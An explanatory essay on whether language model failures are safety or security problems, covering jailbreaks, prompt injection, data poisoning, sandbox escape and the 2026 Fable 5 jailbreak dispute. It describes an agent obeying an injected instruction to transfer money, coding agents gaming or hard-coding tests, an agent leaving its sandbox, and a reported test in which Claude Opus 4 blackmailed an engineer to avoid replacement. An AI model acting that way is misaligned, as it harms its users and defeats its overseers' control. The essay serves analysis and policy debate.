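# Language model failures as security or safety problems, and what boxing a model's behaviour would require

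## What do "safety", "security" and "boxing" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and office software on these models, and the products fail in ways that older software rarely did. For example, a chatbot can explain how to make a poison, or an assistant that reads its owner's email can follow an instruction hidden in a message. Some researchers treat such failures as security breaches. Others treat them as product defects and look for the cause in how the makers built the product. The choice between these views affects who tests a model, what counts as a repair, and whether it makes sense to try confinement, the usual way to handle untrusted software.

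### How a model writes, refuses and acts

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence so far is the model's context. In a commercial chatbot, the context usually starts with instructions from the company that runs the service, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any documents or web pages the software has fetched.

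The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens. Special markers show where each part starts and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the computation forces the model to follow instructions in one part and treat the text in another only as data. Training on examples makes it do so most of the time. A well-written database program, by contrast, passes the command and the customer's name through separate channels, so a name can never run as a command.

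*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of learning. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, so that it predicts the examples better. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others.

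Refusals come mostly from post-training. Developers reward the model for declining a request for, say, a nerve agent recipe, and it learns to decline similar requests. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency, and no code checks the request against a list of forbidden subjects. Writing from a safety engineering perspective, Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of such a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Engineers cannot work out its behaviour from the design, as they hope to do with conventional software.

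The product people use contains more than the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. One of those parts may be a filter, a program that classifies text by its meaning and blocks what it classifies as harmful.

An agent is a language model connected to tools so that its output causes actions, such as running code or sending mail. The developer lists the available commands in the context, with instructions for writing them. When the model's output contains a command, an ordinary program runs it and pastes the result into the context, and the model continues from there. Arranging a dinner may take a dozen such rounds, involving a calendar, several restaurant websites and a mailbox. Output that would only have been a bad sentence in a chatbot can send a message or delete a folder when it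 comes from an agent. Every web page or email that the agent opens also adds a stranger's words to the same context as its owner's instructions.

### Two tests for telling safety from security

Engineers used the words "safety" and "security" long before anyone applied them to AI. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Two tests nevertheless recur, and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents both.

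One way to distinguish safety from security is by intent. Nuclear treaties and negotiations have long used this distinction, with safety meaning the prevention of accidents and security meaning protection against people who intend harm. A stuck valve is a safety problem, or a security problem if a saboteur jammed it.

The other distinction is based on the direction of harm. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes a short version from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings and security the harm the surroundings do to the system. Khlaaf makes the same distinction.

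The two tests often give the same result. By both, a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian is a safety failure, and the theft of a company's model is a security breach. The results differ when someone deliberately uses a working chatbot to hurt a third person. This is a security problem if we classify it by intent, but a safety problem if we classify it by direction, because the harm runs outward from the system. Much of the disagreement over language models concerns cases like this. Some events are also a security failure first and then a safety failure, as in Zhao's example of a cyberattack that disables a train's brakes.

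The distinction matters because safety and security engineers collect different evidence. Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. Zhao reports that the international guide for safety standards defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. In a worked example, Khlaaf rates the hazard of a language model's completions encoding bias against some groups as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which in that scheme means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

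An estimate of that sort is much less useful once there is an opponent. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that would happen by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the conditions that trigger it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, make the same point with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again to see whether noise has changed anything. A forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

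### What security protects, and from whom

US law names three properties of information that security should protect, and NIST, the US standards institute, repeats the wording in its glossary entry *information security*. Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see the information. Integrity means guarding it against improper alteration or destruction. Availability means that people who need it can get it reliably and in time.

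Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to agents. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, gives examples. An agent loses confidentiality if it leaks a user's credit card number from its memory, integrity if an attacker's text corrupts the notes it keeps between tasks, and availability if it gets stuck in an endless loop of tool calls. It is less obvious which of the three a chatbot loses when it explains a poison to anyone who asks.

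A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can do and what is being protected. For a law firm whose assistant summarises incoming mail, the attacker might be anyone who can send the firm a message and wants a copy of a client's file. This attacker can write any text in the message but cannot log in or change the firm's software. The firm wants to protect the confidentiality of its client files. An engineer can test this by sending hostile messages and checking whether a file gets out. If the attacker were instead an employee with a password, screening incoming mail would not help.

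Lin and colleagues use a similar scheme of asset, adversary and vulnerability, where the vulnerability is the weakness that the adversary exploits. *International AI Safety Report 2026* broadens threat modelling further. Its glossary describes it as a way to anticipate how a system could be exploited or misused "or otherwise cause harm", which includes accidents with no attacker. Khlaaf objects to this kind of broadening. Threat modelling was developed to protect a system from its surroundings, and Khlaaf considers it poorly suited to measuring the harm a system does to others. Khlaaf would keep it as one component of a wider safety assessment.

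### Whose definitions?

Lin and colleagues wrote their paper to settle how "safety" and "security" are used in AI, and they distinguish the two by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is the ability to remain "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", with confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while one that an attacker manipulates into writing malicious code has a security problem.

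This scheme is attractive because it matches each problem to people with the right tools, and the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts both definitions. But intent can be hard to judge. Qi and colleagues mention people who provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened with Microsoft's Tay. The definitions also fit some cases poorly. For example, someone who directly asks for malicious code and gets it intends harm but has hardly attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations.

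Official usage differs. The 2026 international report defines an AI system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Its glossary defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or a leak of the model's source code. A criminal getting malware from a chatbot is therefore a safety problem under the report's definitions and a security problem under Lin and colleagues' scheme. Lin and colleagues were aware of this conflict, and noted that the 2025 edition already counted use "for nefarious purposes" as a safety matter. Ghosh and colleagues, like the report, use safety to cover both accidental and adversarial harm.

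Governments also use the terms inconsistently. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, stressing national security and criminal misuse. Zhao complains that Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues imagine how this confusion could weaken regulation. In their example, academics call for "AI safety" rules and mean these to include defence against attackers, but the officials who draft the rules read the phrase narrowly and omit that defence.

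It makes sense to let a failure count as both a safety problem and a security problem. Safety can then mean freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Security can mean protection of stated assets or rules against someone who is trying to defeat them. A wrong dose recommended by mistake is only a safety problem, while the hijacked train is both. The assets or rules must be stated because an attacker has nothing to breach until someone has said what is protected.

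### Alignment, jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking

Alignment is the degree to which a model aims at what its developers and users intend. In an example of misalignment from Ghosh and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "plan my day efficiently", and it cancels a doctor's appointment and a family event to free more hours for work.

Khlaaf's main complaint is that many people use "aligned" and "safe" as if they meant the same thing. Meeting the designer's intent is a system requirement, whereas safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system meets that requirement. In Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car, the system requirement is that the car move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres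 per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement perfectly and still run someone off the road. Similarly, a model that helps its user write a fraudulent letter is well aligned with that user but may still harm the person who receives the letter.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model might decline to explain how to build a bomb, but write out the steps when the user asks for a scene in a novel where an engineer explains the work to an apprentice. Qi and colleagues argue that such an attack is a security failure even when little harm follows, because the refusal is itself a property worth protecting. They are answering critics who say that instructions obtained this way tend to be naive and impractical.

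In prompt injection, the model treats text from a third party as an instruction, although it was supplied as material to read. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent fetches a web page containing a command to ignore its previous instructions and transfer money, and the agent makes the transfer. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Writers do not always distinguish the two; Lin and colleagues, for instance, also use "prompt injection" for cases where an attacker gets a chatbot past its own safety filters.

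Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not want, does not require an attacker. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests might edit the tests so that they always pass and leave the program broken. The international report calls the underlying fault goal misspecification, meaning that the score was an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted.

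### Boxing the environment and boxing the behaviour

Boxing means limiting what a model can do or output by a mechanism that does not depend on the model's choice. So a trained refusal is not a box, however reliable it is. The idea predates today's language models and covers two different tasks.

Boxing the environment limits which files, networks and machines a model can reach. The usual method is a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to everything outside it. Boxing the behaviour limits which answers a model may give and which actions it may take, regardless of what it can reach.

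Suppose a bank installs an assistant on a computer with no network connection, where it can open only one folder of product leaflets. A retired customer asks what to do with her savings, and the assistant advises her to put them all into a single speculative fund. She does, and loses the money. The sandbox worked as intended, since no file leaked and the assistant touched no other machine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to "directly affect the external world", but the assistant caused this harm indirectly, through a customer who acted on its advice.

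The bank could instead have boxed the assistant's behaviour by allowing it to reply only with the title of one of the leaflets. That rule would have blocked the ruinous advice even if the assistant had access to the bank's whole network, but it would also have blocked nearly everything that made the assistant useful. To write a looser rule, the bank would have to specify which savings advice is acceptable for which customers, in terms that a machine could check before the customer saw the answer.

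## Which failures are security problems, and which only look like them?

The two usual tests, intent and the direction of harm, don't classify every language model failure. Security protects stated assets or rules, so it also helps to ask whose rule a failure broke. We can then ask whether the failure would happen if nobody were trying to cause it, because a fault that ordinary customers run into needs repair whether or not an attacker finds it.

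Six cases illustrate the distinction. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it cites a judgment that no court gave. A coding agent writes a program that returns the answers its tests expect and does nothing else. A user talks a chatbot into giving advice on building a weapon. An assistant opens an email with hidden text and sends its owner's files to a stranger. An agent needs a file that its sandbox does not contain, and breaks out to fetch it. A company trains a model on web pages that someone has altered to corrupt the model.

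| Failure | Is there an attacker? | Which way does the harm run? | Whose rule did it break? | Would it occur if nobody sought it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal citation | No | Outward, to the lawyer, the client and the court | No rule that protects an asset | Yes |
| Coding agent games its tests | No outsider | Outward, to whoever relies on the program | The user's, usually unstated | Yes |
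| User obtains weapons advice | Yes, the user | Outward, to strangers | The developer's | Sometimes |
| Hidden text makes an assistant leak files | Yes, the sender | Inward, to the owner's files | The owner's | Rarely |
| Agent leaves its sandbox to finish a task | No outsider | Outward from the agent, inward to other machines | The operator's | Yes |
| Model trained on poisoned data | Yes, whoever altered the data | Inward to the model, then outward to its users | The developer's | Not the planted fault, but similar ones do |

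### Where the tests disagree

The email is the clearest security problem. A stranger wanted the files, the harm came from outside, and the owner had never agreed to share them. NIST's (2025) catalogue of attacks on AI systems calls the attacker's power here resource control, the ability to change a document that the model will later read. Only the last test leaves some doubt, because the underlying weakness is an ordinary defect that an attacker can trigger at will. An assistant that obeys text in emails might also obey an innocent line, such as a forwarded request that a colleague send over the whole folder, and the owner would then lose the same files without any attacker.

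Under all four tests, the invented citation is a safety problem rather than a security problem. Ghosh and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also classify hallucinations (confident false statements) under safety. It is less clear what kind of safety problem this is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts risks partly by who the adversary is: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment, and no one in a mistake. Its example of a mistake is an AI system that takes a sarcastic remark seriously and suggests using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

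The invented citation may also be a mistake, or it may be a case of misalignment, and the lawyer would see the same false citation either way. Shah and colleagues count an output as misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the model or its training, even if the model can't put it into words. If researchers could read from the model's internal activity that the judgment was fictitious, the citation is a case of misalignment. If the model contained no such information, the citation is a mistake.

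The coding agent has no outside attacker either, yet it defeats a check that somebody set up, which resembles a breach. But programmers mostly write tests to catch their own errors. Like a checksum on a noisy line, such tests offer little protection against an opponent who can read them. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 hard-coded answers 67% less often, on average, than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a weblog post about that report, the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces an instruction that reduced the habit much further. The model is instructed to write a general solution and to speak up if the task is unreasonable or a test is wrong. This response to an instruction fits a defect better than an attack, since an attacker would not stop when asked.

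The sandbox case is harder to classify. The agent broke the operator's explicit access rule and reached machines that were off limits, as an intruder would. But nobody told it to break out, and it was only trying to finish its assignment. If security means protection against someone who is trying to defeat a rule, the answer depends on whether an agent counts as someone. Shah and colleagues plan some of their defences as if it does, treating the model as an untrusted insider. An engineer could also ignore motives, in which case the broken sandbox might be a containment failure, like a steam leak. But unlike steam, a capable agent can look for the weakest point, so even without malice it could turn a rare fault into a regular event, as an attacker can.

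An attacker who poisons training data may finish the work months before anyone is harmed. NIST describes one method. Publishers of training data sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages, and an attacker can buy some of those domains and replace their content. The resulting model might drop its refusals whenever a particular phrase appears, or suggest insecure code to programmers. This is a security breach on both tests, since there is an attacker and a rule was broken. The model is also misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition, which counts incorrect training data among the intrinsic reasons for a model's behaviour.

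A model can also learn to write insecure code from pages that careless programmers posted in good faith. Two models might then produce the same insecure line, one because of an attack and the other because of careless training data, and the two problems need different repairs. NIST suggests that publishers issue cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the data, so that people who download a page can check that nobody has swapped it. This would catch an attacker's swap but not the careless programmers' code, which was already insecure when they posted it.

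### The jailbreak, where the customer is the attacker

As *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) explains, "jailbreaking" traditionally meant bypassing the security restrictions on a mobile device, particularly one running Apple's iOS, to gain unauthorised control over it. The attacker was often the phone's owner. Someone who gets weapons advice from a chatbot is likewise a customer with an account, perhaps a paid one, who breaks only the developer's rule. This leaks no other customer's data and leaves the model unchanged for the next customer, but it puts at risk strangers who may never have used the product.

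Jailbreaking and prompt injection also have different targets, as Willison (2024) insisted in the post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison defines a jailbreak as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on the application built on top of the model (quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

NIST treats a jailbreak as an attack on the system, even though no other customer suffers. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal. Besides attacks on availability, integrity and privacy, it lists a fourth goal for generative AI, "misuse enablement", in which the attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on the system's use. These restrictions include trained refusals and the owner's written instructions to the model. This category covers jailbreaking a chatbot into explaining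 a poison, which fits poorly under the other three. NIST also notes that similar techniques often work on different models and for different kinds of misuse, so it can classify them without deciding which misuse matters.

This view is practical for a developer, who can state a rule, assume that anyone with an account may try to defeat it, and hire people to try. But the view makes the developer's policy the protected asset. If the policy forbids swearing, a user who gets the model to swear has committed the same kind of breach as one who gets weapons advice.

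Lin and colleagues also list jailbreaks under security, but under their scheme a jailbreak is a security failure in a safety mechanism. They class content filters and the training that produces refusals as safety mechanisms, and training against deliberate attack as a security mechanism. They make a similar point about emergency shutdown mechanisms, which need protection from tampering, as a building's fire suppression system does.

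Other researchers treat jailbreaks mainly as evidence about alignment. According to *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), concern about misalignment is the main motive for jailbreak research, because a jailbreak directly tests whether a model departs from its intended behaviour. The argument is that "do not help people cause serious harm" is a simple rule that appears throughout human writing and that developers have trained models on for years. If a model still breaks the rule when a request takes an unusual form, it has probably learned something narrower than the rule.

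The known techniques give this argument some support. In one family, which NIST calls mismatched generalisation, the user puts the request in a form that the model understands but that its refusal training did not cover, such as a less common language. A pharmacist who accepts a good forgery may still understand the rules on prescriptions, but one who refuses a drug to people who ask in English and gives it to anyone who asks in Welsh does not understand them.

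Research on what happens inside models also suggests a general shortcoming in how developers train refusals. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks of small open models exploited weaknesses already present when the model reads the plain harmful request. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between models that represent text internally in similar ways. These results do not refute the security view, since security engineers are used to weaknesses that many products share.

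Calling a jailbreak misalignment requires saying whom the model should be aligned with, because a jailbroken model does what its user wants. One family of jailbreak techniques that NIST describes, competing objectives, sets the model's tendency to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a future general AI aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase this risk. A jailbreak may therefore show that a model departs from its developer's aims partly because it follows its user's instructions so readily.

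Sceptics think a jailbreak proves little about security or alignment, because the user worked to get the result. When a confidence trickster talks an honest bank clerk into a bad transfer, we do not conclude that the clerk is crooked. On this view, we can learn a good deal about how a model treats ordinary customers from an answer that took only a slight rephrasing, but little from one that took weeks of automated search.

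The sceptics' case therefore depends on measurements of how hard jailbreaking is, and those measurements are unreliable. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) cites a 2024 test by Souly and colleagues of 38 jailbreaks, only two of which achieved meaningful success while leaving the model reasonably competent. Jailbreaks that made models more willing to help typically made their answers much worse. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that weaker automated judges often counted an answer as a success because it was not a refusal, even when it contained nothing harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) finds that the choice of judge changes conclusions about how strong attacks are and how much defences help. Lenient judging makes jailbreaks look more dangerous than they are, which supports the sceptics. However, the 2024 test used older models,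 so it is a poor guide to what today's models would reveal.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested seven models against three attacks, holding each attack fixed while varying the model's prior state. Success rates rose or fell substantially. Most evaluations start from a fresh conversation, but people mostly use models that already have something in their context. If that context can weaken a refusal, the attacker's effort does not fully explain the failure. Effort is still a reasonable guide to what a jailbreak is evidence of, but testers would have to measure it on models in the states people actually use them in.

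### Misaligned, or never properly constrained?

People who call a jailbroken model misaligned may mean that it has an aim that conflicts with its developer's, or only that the developer tried to train in a restriction and partly failed. The second is a failure to align the model, but it doesn't imply that the model has a hidden aim.

Shah and colleagues' broad definition of misalignment covers failures caused by a bad internal goal and failures caused by an error in the training data, because both causes are intrinsic to the system. They use a narrower term, deceptive alignment, for a system that pursues a long-term goal its makers do not want, knows that they do not want it, and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. Writing in 2025, they said they had seen models learn unintended goals from training, but not yet long-term ones.

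If a model has a conflicting aim, we should expect it to pursue that aim without being asked, persist when the wording changes, and try another method if one is blocked. If it is poorly constrained, we should expect it to fail on some phrasings and not others, and often to improve when told plainly what to do. Most jailbreaks look like failures of a poorly constrained model.

Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on attacks in which the user's text imitates the style of the model's own reasoning. Rewording the text in a different style, without changing its meaning, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. The models had apparently mistaken the user's text for their own reasoning, which is alarming but does not suggest that they had a goal of helping criminals.

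It is harder to tell whether a failure is a security problem when the model misbehaves without being asked to. In another test of Claude Opus 4, which Willison also recounts, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that an engineer was about to replace the model and was having an affair, and the model's instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values, the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs.

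Nobody had asked the model to blackmail anyone, which suggests that it had a conflicting aim. But the testers had built a conflict into the story and drawn the model's attention to its own goals, so it may simply have reasoned its way to a solution that its training had not ruled out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the instructions and the stakes and see whether the behaviour persists.

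The right fix depends on why the model failed. If it is only poorly constrained, the developer can train it on the cases it missed or box its behaviour. More training could make things worse if the model has a conflicting aim. Shah and colleagues warn that a developer who uses a monitor's alarms as a training signal may teach the model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

### The same behaviour under different threat models

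Whether weapons advice is a security breach depends on what the operator has undertaken to protect. Suppose a public chatbot and a defence laboratory's internal assistant run on the same model and give the same answer about an explosive. In the chatbot's threat model, any account holder is a possible attacker and the ban on weapons help is the rule to protect, so a user who gets the answer has breached its security. The laboratory's threat model covers outsiders who want its documents, so a chemist there who gets the answer to a work question has broken no rule. If the answer contains a wrong quantity and the chemist is hurt, the laboratory has a safety problem but no security breach.

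People can disagree about whether a behaviour is a security problem. Willison relates that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over what it considered a jailbreak, but that the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the government's report, called the same behaviour "the model working as intended".

The label can also affect who is blamed. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company replied that he had violated its terms of use and intentionally worked around its safety filters. Its lawyers said that the model had pointed him to support resources more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions. The family disputes this and accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns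 about flattery and safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a statement to PC Gamer that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else". *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, on a variety of grounds.

In OpenAI's account, a user defeated a safeguard, as in a jailbreak, while in the family's account, a product failed a vulnerable customer, which can happen without an attacker. OpenAI's legal argument doesn't depend entirely on an attacker either. In the passage that Futurism quotes, its lawyers blame "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use", among other things, and a person can use a product in an unintended way without trying to defeat a safeguard. A developer that expects distressed teenagers among its customers could plan both for people who disguise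 a request to get past a filter and for people who need protection however they phrase it.

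## When is a model's capability itself the security problem?

A user who wants something harmful doesn't always need to disguise the request. Suppose someone pastes a file from a hospital's booking system into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with it. The model replies that an overlong patient name would overwrite part of the program's memory. A programmer who maintains the system could use that answer to repair it, but a thief who stole the file could ask the same question and use the answer to break in.

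An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Attackers and defenders do the same work until they find one. Even a repair can help an attacker, who can compare the old code with the new to locate the vulnerability, then attack machines that still run the old version. Writing an exploit doesn't prove bad intent, since companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, and the testers write exploits to show that a vulnerability is real. The testers have the owner's permission, but a model can't determine that from the code.

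### Can a model be safe by itself?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers expect too much of models here. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they start from the premise that the harm an output does usually depends on how someone uses it. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks the reader into opening something malicious. The text may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, which a colleague's email could also do. The danger is in the attachment.

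Their next premise is that the model doesn't have this context. The attacker prepares the attachment elsewhere and asks the model only for the email, so even perfect judgment wouldn't make up for the missing information. The developer can prevent the misuse only by making the model refuse to write any emails, which would also stop a shop from using it to advertise a sale.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Defences against phishing, for example, include email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. The same reasoning applies to disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later. It also applies to biological weapons, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary bioengineering. The argument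 would hold even if developers could prevent every jailbreak, because the phisher never asks for anything forbidden.

The essay acknowledges that the premises do not cover every case. Some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and the essay's example is sexual abuse imagery of children. It originally included intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has agreed. The essay accepts the correction but adds that refusing all nude images is still a worthwhile tradeoff, which many developers make. This concession weakens the general argument, because a developer can reasonably block a whole class of requests without knowing anyone's purpose if the class has few legitimate uses or the possible harm is great enough.

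Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), similarly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

In cybersecurity, a capability comes closest to being dangerous in every context when it helps attackers much more than defenders. Anthropic uses this asymmetry to set the filters on its model Claude Fable 5, according to its July 2026 post on the model's safeguards. It prohibits help with ransomware, which locks a victim's files for extortion, and with sabotaging power or water systems. It also blocks exploit writing and penetration testing, which it calls "high-risk dual use", until it has better ways to recognise legitimate professionals. It treats debugging, and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, as benign.

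Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software. Finding vulnerabilities is even harder to classify. The company tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and treats finding the rest as low-risk. A few weeks earlier, a dispute over this distinction had led to the model being withdrawn from the market.

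### The Fable 5 case

In April 2026, Anthropic released a model called Mythos to 12 partner companies, and later to about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks. The partners were to use it to repair their own software before attackers had a similar model.

On June 9, Anthropic released two products built on the same newer model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

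Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then tested Fable 5. Most of what the public knows about their report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read it at Anthropic's request. Moussouris writes in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers collected open-source code with published vulnerabilities and wrote new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

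Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source at the company said the government gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

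Reuters reported that Lutnick, in his letter, cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. In a post recounted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer product and the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to repair the barrier or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei refused. Sacks also argued that Anthropic could hardly call a bypass minor when it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

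If only safeguards make a model safe enough to release to the public, officials have reasonable grounds to worry about a flaw in them before anyone has shown how much of the model's dangerous capability it exposes. An official told Axios that the order covered only Anthropic because other companies' models did not surpass the level that Mythos had set. Some reports also mentioned a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. But Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the outlet behind this report could not say what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak.

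Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company had never promised perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and it argued that a rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers. Its later tests found that three less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

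Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders find, fix and test faults every day, and in her view the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. But *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the model has to find a vulnerability to repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for targets. Moussouris didn't think anyone could remove that possibility without making the model worse at repairs. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that also opposed the order, arguing that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so.

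The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Lutnick determined that safeguards against diversion were adequate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, in a letter described in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

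By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and sent blocked requests to a weaker model. It acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The block rate counts against the claim that it can't be fixed, at least for this one technique. The extra false alarms support the claim about defence, although Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for them.

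### Why the dispute turned on uplift

Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what a person could already get from other tools. If a free scanner finds a vulnerability, a model that also finds it gives an attacker little or no uplift. Narayanan and Kapoor call the added risk marginal risk, and in 2024 they recommended judging a model's release by it. They reported then that openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Mythos came two years later, and the risk needs to be assessed again whenever a stronger model appears.

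Much of the argument over Fable 5 came from confusing two questions: whether a user got the model to do something Anthropic had set it to refuse, and whether an attacker would have gained anything. The model refused to review the code but found the same flaws when told to fix it, so the user did get around the refusal, and the government had reason to call this a jailbreak. But for the vulnerabilities in the report, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests an attacker would have gained nothing. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so a user could bypass a filter without obtaining anything dangerous.

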